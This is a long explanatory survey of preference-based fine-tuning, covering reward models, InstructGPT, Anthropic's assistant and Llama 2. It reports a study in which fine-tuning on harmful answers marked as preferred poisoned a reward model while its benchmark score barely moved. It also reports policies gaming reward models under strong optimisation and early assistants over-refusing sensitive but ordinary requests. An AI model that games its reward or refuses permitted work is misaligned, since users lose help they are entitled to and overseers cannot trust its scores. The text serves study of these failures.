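Researchers sometimes reverse the sign of supervised training deliberately, to make a model forget private or copyrighted text. This method is called gradient ascent because it increases the loss on that text instead of reducing it. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it to remove some biographies from a model that had learned those of 200 invented authors. The model's general abilities quickly collapsed, and it wrote gibberish.

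The three answers show why the model does not learn an opposite answer instead. If the demonstration is B, reversed training changes the logits by +0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and +0.3 for C. Both A and C become more probable, although raters liked A best and C least. The demonstration contains no information about which answer is worst, so reversing the sign cannot teach the policy to prefer it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the target's probability can fall because training boosts any other tokens.

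Reversed supervised training also doesn't stop on its own. The push on B's logit is −(1 − p_B), which approaches −1 as B becomes improbable, so the updates continue at nearly full strength long after the model has stopped writing B. In a network with shared weights, these updates also damage everything else the model has learned. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that the loss on text the model was supposed to remember exploded within tens of steps. A policy gradient update, by contrast, stops pushing down an answer once the policy no longer samples it.

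Part of the difference between the two failures comes from the KL penalty, which OpenAI's run had and plain gradient ascent lacks. Zhang and colleagues obtained much more readable text with a loss that compares the model with a reference model and stops lowering the probability of unwanted text once it is low enough. This kind of restraint preserves fluency but gives the model no information about which fluent answer people would like least.

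Reversed labels allow a closer comparison because the same data can train both kinds of model. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a Llama-based reward model trained on 26 million comparisons and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. Before the further training, the model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of them overall and in 86% of those from seven other fields, such as law and home safety. A control model trained to prefer politer medical answers scored the harmful answer higher in only about 10%.

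They also fine-tuned the underlying language model on the same harmful answers. It then gave the harmful answer a higher average probability per token in 54% of test pairs, up from 25%. Supervised fine-tuning never used the sound answers, which may explain part of the gap, but DPO used both kinds and reached only 67%.

The reward model's preferences were only partly reversed. On broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs. Its overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, so a developer who checked just that figure could easily have missed the change.

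## Reddit summaries in 2020, trained by imitation and by reward

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, marked TL;DR for "too long; didn't read". In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used these summaries to compare training by imitation with training by reward on the same posts. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and trained supervised models to reproduce those summaries. They then trained copies of these models to produce summaries that a reward model scored highly. Raters compared the output of both kinds of model with the posters' own summaries.

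### The case against imitation

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons to expect imitation to fall short. The best known is that the loss does not measure how much an error matters. An invented fact can add as much to the loss as a harmless synonym, as in the earlier example of "Thursday" and "scared".

This argument applies only to models that still make mistakes. Someone who was frightened on a Tuesday may write "frightened" or "scared" but will hardly ever write "Thursday", so a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn to avoid the false word. A real model always has some avoidable loss left, and the objective gives no priority to reducing the part that comes from false statements. Suppose that poor predictions of wording add 20 to the loss on an average summary and those of facts add 2. Reducing the wording part by a tenth then lowers the loss as much as getting every fact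 right.

Imitation also trains the policy to give probability to careless demonstrations, which limits how good it can become. If a policy reproduced the posters' distribution perfectly, raters would prefer its summary to a poster's half the time, because both would be draws from the same distribution. Always taking the most probable next token may do somewhat better by avoiding some of the posters' rarer mistakes.

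The remaining reason is a mismatch between training and use. During supervised training, the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote. When it writes a summary, each token follows the model's own earlier tokens, so one early mistake can lead to a sentence unlike any in the demonstrations. Reward training scores complete summaries that the model wrote, so it also covers the text that follows such mistakes.

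### The raters and the reward model

The researchers wanted to avoid the labelling problems of 2019. They hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held individual video calls with them, according to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The contractors earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per summary, so they had less reason to hurry.

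Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points). The difference may be due to chance, but a rater's choice predicted a researcher's about as well as another researcher's choice did.

Stiennon and colleagues started the reward model from the supervised summariser and trained it on 64,832 comparisons between summaries, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The summaries came from the Reddit posters, the supervised models, successive policies and several simpler methods.

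After training, they shifted all the scores by a constant so that the posters' summaries averaged 0. This changes no predicted preference, but it matters when training also uses a fixed reward. In 2024, researchers from Hugging Face and elsewhere rebuilt the system with open models. They suspect that the original system gave a reward of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token, because the reward model had learned to give meaningful scores only at that token. Under this rule, the policy would learn to finish its summaries because complete ones score around 0, but it would learn never to finish if they typically scored −5.

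The policy then trained with PPO on one million of its own summaries, with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. This step took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

### A small model against a large one

When raters compared model summaries with the Reddit posters' own, they preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on reward 61% of the time. They preferred those from a 12-billion-parameter supervised model 43% of the time, so changing the objective helped more than making the model about ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on reward reached 70%.

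Raters also graded summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. Reward training improved all four, coverage most of all. Raters gave the top overall grade to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of those written by the posters. OpenAI acknowledged that the policy still wrote inaccurate summaries and that the posters' summaries were not the best that people could write.

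Some of the improvement came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, and the policies came to write summaries of nearly the maximum length. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choice from which model wrote the summary and the logarithm of its length relative to the poster's. They then used the regression to predict the raters' choice when the lengths were equal. The correction lowered the larger model's result from 70% to 65%, removing a quarter of its lead over an even split.

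The raters who judged the final summaries also seem to have supplied the training comparisons. In a forum discussion of the project, titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, one commenter compared this to evaluating a model on its training data. A policy tuned to certain people's choices will please those people more than one that was not. The Hugging Face reproduction partly answers this objection because its judge, GPT-3.5, did not supply the comparisons, though it has biases of its own. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best policy with 6.9 billion parameters to the posters' own nearly 80% of the time.

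The policies also worked on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, although the comparisons and reinforcement learning had used only Reddit posts. The articles were more than twice as long as the posts and written in a very different style. Raters scored the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries nearly as high as the reference summaries, and higher after a correction for length. This is good evidence that the policies learned something general about summarising. Beating the reference summaries is less impressive, because the same raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

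### The missing baseline

Stiennon and colleagues changed both the training method and the source of the data. The supervised models learned from Reddit users who wrote quickly and for free, while the reward-trained models also learned from paid, carefully trained raters. A fair test of the two methods would have spent the same money on good demonstrations and fine-tuned a model on those. OpenAI says the researchers left this comparison out because of its cost.

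The omission does not affect the finding that reward training can produce summaries better than the demonstrations it starts from. But it leaves open whether comparisons are a better use of money than good demonstrations. Some of the gap between 43% and 61% may be due to the contractors taking more care than the posters. If a model trained by imitation tends to match the quality of its writers, better writers would have raised the supervised result too.

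Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closest to running the missing test. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. Reddit summaries were one of their four tasks, and the models had up to 8 billion parameters. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best results came from using mostly comparisons, after some supervised fine-tuning. On summaries, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

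These results favour comparisons, but the demonstrations were again the posters' own summaries, so this experiment did not test good demonstrations either. The models learned from the comparisons through DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries.

Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of about $0.67 for a human comparison and $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration. At those rates, 64,832 comparisons would cost about $43,000, which would buy 43,000 to 87,000 demonstrations. Summaries by trained writers would probably cost more, but the missing baseline might still have had tens of thousands of such summaries.

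Studies of other tasks also suggest that a supervised baseline's performance depends heavily on its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making benchmarks when the prompts were varied and the demonstrations included reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that, given the same budget of generated answers, supervised fine-tuning on a carefully mixed dataset could generalise better than reinforcement learning.

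The forum commenter also pointed out that the project combined a new kind of data, comparisons, with a particular way of using it, reinforcement learning, so the results did not show how much each contributed. In the experiments described earlier, Swamy and colleagues separated the two on the same task and found that training on new samples ranked by a reward model worked better than learning directly from the comparisons. This advantage stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the comparisons. They expect it to vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then fully determine the best policy.

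### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8, roughly as much as tripling the data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data began to approach the accuracy of a single human judge.

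Hugging Face's reproduction shows a similar trend. Its reward models reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% accuracy with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling. The held-out comparisons were a demanding test because they covered 241 pairings of summary sources, while the training data covered 47.

Accuracy also depended on how strongly the rater felt, which the released data record on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest of these reward models was right on 79.5% of comparisons rated 1 and 76.5% of those rated 9, but on 58.9% of those rated 4 and 58.1% of those rated 6. The scale probably runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other. Hugging Face's accuracy table has no row for 5, the midpoint, which fits this reading, although Hugging Face takes 1 to mean very low confidence and finds the high accuracy there puzzling. If the scale does run this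 way, the reward model did best where people saw the clearest difference between the summaries.

Average accuracy does not show which kinds of error a reward model detects, so Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on edited summaries. They asked raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. They also made false versions of the posters' summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them, so that a summary might say the wrong partner had ended a relationship. The table shows how often the reward models gave the better version the higher score, and how often a separate group of people chose it.

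| Test | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit that improved the summary | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Original against swapped roles | 92.9% | 97.2% | not given |
| Improving edit that shortened the summary | not given | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The swapped roles are directly relevant to the case against imitation because a swap changes very few words but makes the summary false. The reward models nearly always gave the false version the lower score. They had learned to do this from judgements of whole summaries, without labels showing which words were wrong.

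The last row shows a bias towards length. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, the reward model often scored the original higher. People showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Lengths differed only slightly in the training data. In the released comparisons, the median chosen summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. The policies still ended up near the maximum length, because reinforcement learning keeps changing a policy in whatever way raises its score.

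The reward models trained on Reddit summaries also predicted which of two news summaries raters would prefer. The 6.7-billion-parameter model matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

### Word overlap and log probability

Researchers had long evaluated summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference written by a person. One version, ROUGE-L, counts the words that appear in both texts in the same order. Like the likelihood loss, ROUGE does not measure how much an error matters. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" loses one matching word, the same as changing "frightened" to "scared". If the reference says "Anna lent Ben money", a simple word count gives "Ben lent Anna money" a perfect score.

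ROUGE scores matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the reward-trained policies.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the log probability that a supervised model gives to a summary could serve as a measure of its quality. If learning to imitate the posters' summaries also taught a model what makes a summary good, better summaries should tend to be more probable. On pairs from the reward-trained policies, raters preferred the more probable summary at most half the time, and larger supervised models did not reliably do better. The reward model still agreed with raters on about 62% of these pairs. The pairs were probably hard to judge, because both summaries came from policies that had already learned to avoid the faults the reward model could detect.

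### Stronger optimisation

A reward model that scores ordinary summaries well may still fail on the unusual ones that a policy learns to write. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different weight on the KL penalty. A lower weight means stronger optimisation. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the summaries the posters had written.

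Light optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually the score became anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a 28-year-old posts to ask whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A moderately optimised policy summarised the question in plain English. A heavily optimised policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with an obscene demand to change a policy. The post did not mention postponing anything or any logistical problem. The summary packs many apparent details into a few words, which may have raised its score because detail usually improves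 an ordinary summary.

The best summaries in this experiment had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of the posters' summaries. To score much higher, a policy had to write text unlike almost anything the posters had written, and the reward model was extrapolating when it scored that text.

Stiennon and colleagues also generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with the reward model. Optimising either measure too strongly made the summaries worse.

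Researchers at Hugging Face unintentionally produced a similar failure. In two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence from the supervised model rose to about 50 and 85. The penalty had a weight of 0.05, so it subtracted only 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The scores rose by more than this, and both runs achieved a higher total reward than the others. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the posters' less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

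## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant in 2022

Summarising Reddit posts is a single task, and a rater can check each summary against its post, whereas users ask a chat assistant for many things, including stories, advice and code. In 2022, two research groups applied the method to such open-ended requests, and later chat assistants followed their approach. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow written instructions. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained an assistant for conversation, which they described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

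| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular crowdworkers, plus others for harmlessness |
| Task | Rank 4 to 9 answers to a prompt | Choose between 2 answers at each turn of a conversation |
| Data for the reward model | 33,000 prompts | About 160,000 comparisons |
| Parameters in the reward model | 6 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |
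| Supervised fine-tuning on written answers | Yes, about 13,000 prompts | No |

### Ranking four to nine answers

OpenAI hired its contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how often applicants agreed with the researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement.

About 80% of the reward model's training prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote the rest. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and about 96% were in English.

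For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking nine answers requires much less reading than comparing 36 separate pairs, which would contain 72 answers. But the 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 independent ones, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28.

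Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. With nine answers per prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass can update the model on the same answer eight times. After the first update, the model can start to score a top-ranked answer highly because it recognises the text. This lowers the loss on the remaining pairs without teaching the model anything about other answers.

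The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over the pairs of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The program scores all nine answers with the same parameters, computes the 36 losses and averages them for a single update. If all the scores start equal, the top answer wins eight pairs and gets an upward push of 8 × 0.5 / 36 = 0.11. The fifth answer wins four pairs and loses four, so its pushes cancel. The same answer no longer reappears at a later step, and the model's accuracy on unseen comparisons improved greatly. The averaging also gives every prompt equal weight, whereas in the shuffled data a prompt with nine answers counted six times as much as one with four. The new method also needs less computation, because the network processes each answer once instead of eight times.

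### Why the reward model stayed small

OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on unseen comparisons, but its training was less stable. That made it less suitable both as a reward model and as the starting point for the network that PPO uses to estimate the average score. Running two extra networks of that size would also have greatly increased the computation needed. In early tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies.

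### What reward training added

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%).

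GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the supervised baseline is a more informative comparison. The baseline also had 175 billion parameters and was trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had the helpful prompt, but they preferred InstructGPT's answers to the baseline's 73% of the time.

This partly fills the gap left by the Reddit experiment, where the only demonstrations came from unpaid posters. However, the baseline was at a disadvantage because contractors had written 89% of its training prompts, while the test prompts, like most of the reward model's data, came from customers. Its demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for the contractors' prompts. OpenAI didn't test what spending the rankings money on more and longer demonstrations would have achieved.

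The choice of demonstrations mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter models on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist mostly of tasks with easily checked answers. Raters preferred the FLAN model's answers to the baseline's 30% of the time, and the T0 model's 27% of the time. Replacing public data with the contractors' demonstrations therefore changed the win rate about as much as adding reward training did.

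The supervised models also showed that loss and human preference can diverge. Their loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a sign that training should stop. But further passes raised the reward model's scores and the raters' preference for the answers. OpenAI trained for 16 passes and chose the final version by the reward model's score rather than the loss.

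Reward training weakened some of the model's other abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit this, OpenAI added a supervised term to the training objective, based on the log probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. The final policy therefore learned both to earn high scores on its own answers and to predict other people's text. The added term reversed most of the losses without making raters like the answers less. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two of the tests.

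### A choice at every turn

Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the model generated two replies, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the chosen reply, on a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points and no midpoint for ties. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equal. Later systems use the strength of the preference in the loss.

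The researchers collected two kinds of data. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply, which counted as the rejected reply in training.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. If a user asks how to rob a bank, a model trained only on helpfulness scores a detailed plan higher than a refusal. A model trained only on harmlessness tends to score "I can't answer that" higher than a helpful answer, even when the request is innocent.

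Training on a mixture of data worked for both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the reply. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network may in effect first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. Larger networks handled the mixture better. Giving the harmlessness loss ten times its normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

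The policy was harder to balance. Many early versions responded to anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score, whereas being more helpful requires better answers.

The way workers chose replies made this worse. They picked the worse reply in each pair, which labels a single pair as well as picking the better one. But the conversation then continued from the worse reply, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator", but their data consisted mainly of examples of what to avoid. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts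 in reward training, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

### Learning from public votes first

Human comparisons are expensive, so Anthropic first trained its reward models on rankings that already existed online. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this extra stage, which uses data from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia. Readers' votes rank the posts and answers. When a Wikipedia editor reverses vandalism, the edit provides a worse and a better version of the same page.

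The extra stage greatly reduced the number of human comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy, and often raised the final accuracy too. The public rankings reflect different preferences from the crowdworkers', but the network still learns from the rankings how to compare texts by quality before it trains on the smaller dataset.

For helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted an approximate formula for accuracy, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

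accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about 0.5. In the Reddit project, doubling the data had a similar effect, but doubling the model's size added 1.8 points.

### Whether a predicted 70% means 70%

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true. A score difference of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer. If the model is calibrated, raters choose that answer in about 70% of pairs with this difference.

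Accuracy doesn't measure this. Doubling every score would leave accuracy the same, but the model would predict 84% where it used to predict 70%, and the policy would train on score differences twice as large.

Bai and colleagues grouped unseen comparisons by score difference and checked how often the raters had chosen the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their scores predicted.

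This test covered answers like those in the training data. During reward training, the scores predicted larger improvements than crowdworkers found when they compared successive versions of the policy. Much of the discrepancy arose because the predictions were for single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas in the human test the policies being compared wrote every reply.

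Another possible cause is that the model scores all responses on a single scale. Suppose A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and the model predicts both rates correctly by scoring each pair 2 points apart. Its scores for A and C then differ by 4 points, which implies that A beats C 98% of the time, but the real figure may well be lower.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

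As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the improvement required about four times the divergence.

The earlier example with three answers shows the same pattern:

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | KL divergence from the start | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.19 |
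| 1 | 0.377 | 0.77 |

The divergence in the second row is about 16 times as large, and the rise in score is 4 times as large.

Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size t in the policy. The average score changes in proportion to t, because the starting policy was not already the best possible. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum there, and near a minimum a smooth function grows in proportion to t². The rise in score is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

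The relation held for much of the training, which suggests that the policy stayed in the range where this approximation works. Bai and colleagues speculate that training in this range may mostly make existing behaviour more frequent, and that a break in the pattern might indicate new skills. They also found that the lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel. A developer could therefore estimate how a large model would improve from a run on a small one, which takes less compute.

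The KL penalty contributed little to this result. Its weight was only 0.001, so at the usual divergence of less than 100 it subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### New comparisons every week

The reward model became less reliable as the policy's answers improved, because its training data contained few answers of that quality. Anthropic therefore retrained it about once a week for five weeks. Each time, the researchers had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They used several versions of the policy at once to keep the answers varied, since reward training tends to make a policy's answers more alike.

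To check that the improvement didn't come just from having more data, Anthropic's researchers trained two policies, each with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One used only comparisons from the original model. The other used equal shares from the original model, from a version that showed the best of several answers, and from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

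The final reward model was right on 74%, 70% and 67% of unseen comparisons from these three sources, respectively. Accuracy fell because the answers got better and were harder to tell apart, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean a worse reward model.

### How much accuracy disagreement allows

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the preferences of raters they were not trained on by dividing the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of comparisons by raters in the training groups and 69.6% by raters in the group left out. The small drop shows that the models had mostly learned preferences these raters shared.

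A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two raters agree, so a model with 72.4% accuracy may still be able to improve even though agreement is 72.6%. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. The model can do better than a single rater because it learns the majority's choice. *InfAlign* (2024) also compares accuracy with agreement. It reports accuracies of 76% to 78% for reward models on three tasks, and notes that earlier studies often found agreement below 77%.

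The ceiling therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. Two extreme cases would both give InstructGPT's agreement of 72.6%:

- Every pair divides the raters equally, with about 84% on one side. A perfect model would then be right 84% of the time.
- Raters are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 55%. A perfect model would then be right only 72.6% of the time.

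The reward model could thus have been almost perfect or more than 11 points below the best possible accuracy. OpenAI could not easily tell which, because most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. It could have learned which was closer to the truth by collecting several labels for the same pairs.

Anthropic's data also suggest that a reward model can average out individual raters' errors. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, which had learned only from crowdworkers, agreed with the researchers slightly more often.

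### Whose preferences the score represents

The ceiling applies to predicting the preferences of one particular group. Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of its data, all lived in the United States. In an early phase, about 20 people produced 80% of the comparisons. Anthropic selected its regular workers for how well they wrote and conversed, expecting that good writers would also be good judges.

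The researchers' instructions to raters also influenced the scores. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the policy too cautious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can accurately predict it. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the policy.

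A score also leaves out whatever the raters do not check. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to verify facts. The workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward models gave a much higher score to a fluent but subtly wrong account of American elections than to an honest "I don't know".

Neither group claimed to have chosen the right people. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects them, or training models that can adapt to different groups. Bai and colleagues proposed that an independent organisation could create a shared dataset of preferences with a wider range of people involved. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers for *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that it was still unclear how to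 collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective values.

More recent work distinguishes causes of disagreement that an accuracy figure cannot separate. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce the noise, but the paper argues that developers should record and study the signal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters have no real preference and choose only because the task requires an answer. In those cases, more labels would make the average more precise without revealing what anyone wants.

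Pooling raters' preferences can also cause problems when every rater has a good reason for their choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training towards a single selected answer can hide other answers that people would also accept, and cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models tended to learn irrelevant features, such as text formatting, when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

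Training on the share of raters who chose each answer can preserve their disagreement. If two out of three prefer A, the loss is two-thirds of the usual loss for choosing A plus one-third of the loss for choosing B. This loss is lowest when A's score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than B's. A majority vote would record the pair as if all three raters had preferred A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses this kind of share-based label on four public datasets of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 examples. It also tests a reward model that predicts both an average score and how widely opinions vary around it.

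### Human comparisons since 2022

InstructGPT's single sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning is no longer the standard recipe. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) report that developers of open models moved to DPO and automatically checked rewards in 2024, while developers of closed models used many rounds of RLHF. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

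Models now also do much of the work of human raters and writers. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human demonstrations. Academic studies find that AI judgements work about as well as human ones for comparisons, but leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

These comparisons remain expensive. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. The comparisons also go out of date, because they work best when the answers come from the current family of models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and a description of how its developers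 collected them.

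## Ratings, margins and cleaner data in open reward models

Since 2022, developers have published several methods for getting more out of human judgements. Some change the loss to use the strength of a preference or a rating, while others keep the standard loss and focus on removing bad data.

### Llama 2's margin

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, whose chat version trained against reward models fitted to more than 1.4 million of Meta's own comparisons as well as public ones. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The researchers turned this mark into a number m, the margin, and subtracted it from the score difference:

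loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The larger of the two sets of margins they tried ran from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better".

If d is the score difference, this loss at d equals the standard loss at d − m. The gradient on each score has magnitude 1 − σ(d − m), which falls to one half at d = m rather than at d = 0. In Lambert's example, two answers are rated 5 and 2, so the margin is 3. The table compares the two losses for such a pair.

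| Score difference d | Standard loss | Standard push | Loss with m = 3 | Push with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A difference of 3 brings the standard loss down to 0.05, but with the margin the difference has to reach 6.

The drawback of a margin is that score differences no longer translate into probabilities. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 8 to 2, and every rater marks their choice as significantly better. Training with the standard loss gives a score difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which the logistic function correctly converts to an 80% preference for A. Adding a margin of 3 to every comparison raises the difference to 4.10, which converts to 98%. A policy would then be trained on a difference about three times as large, although the raters' choices are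 the same.

The margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better, which were already the easiest. The finished model matched the rater's choice on 81% of pairs marked "significantly better" but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better". Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the policy.

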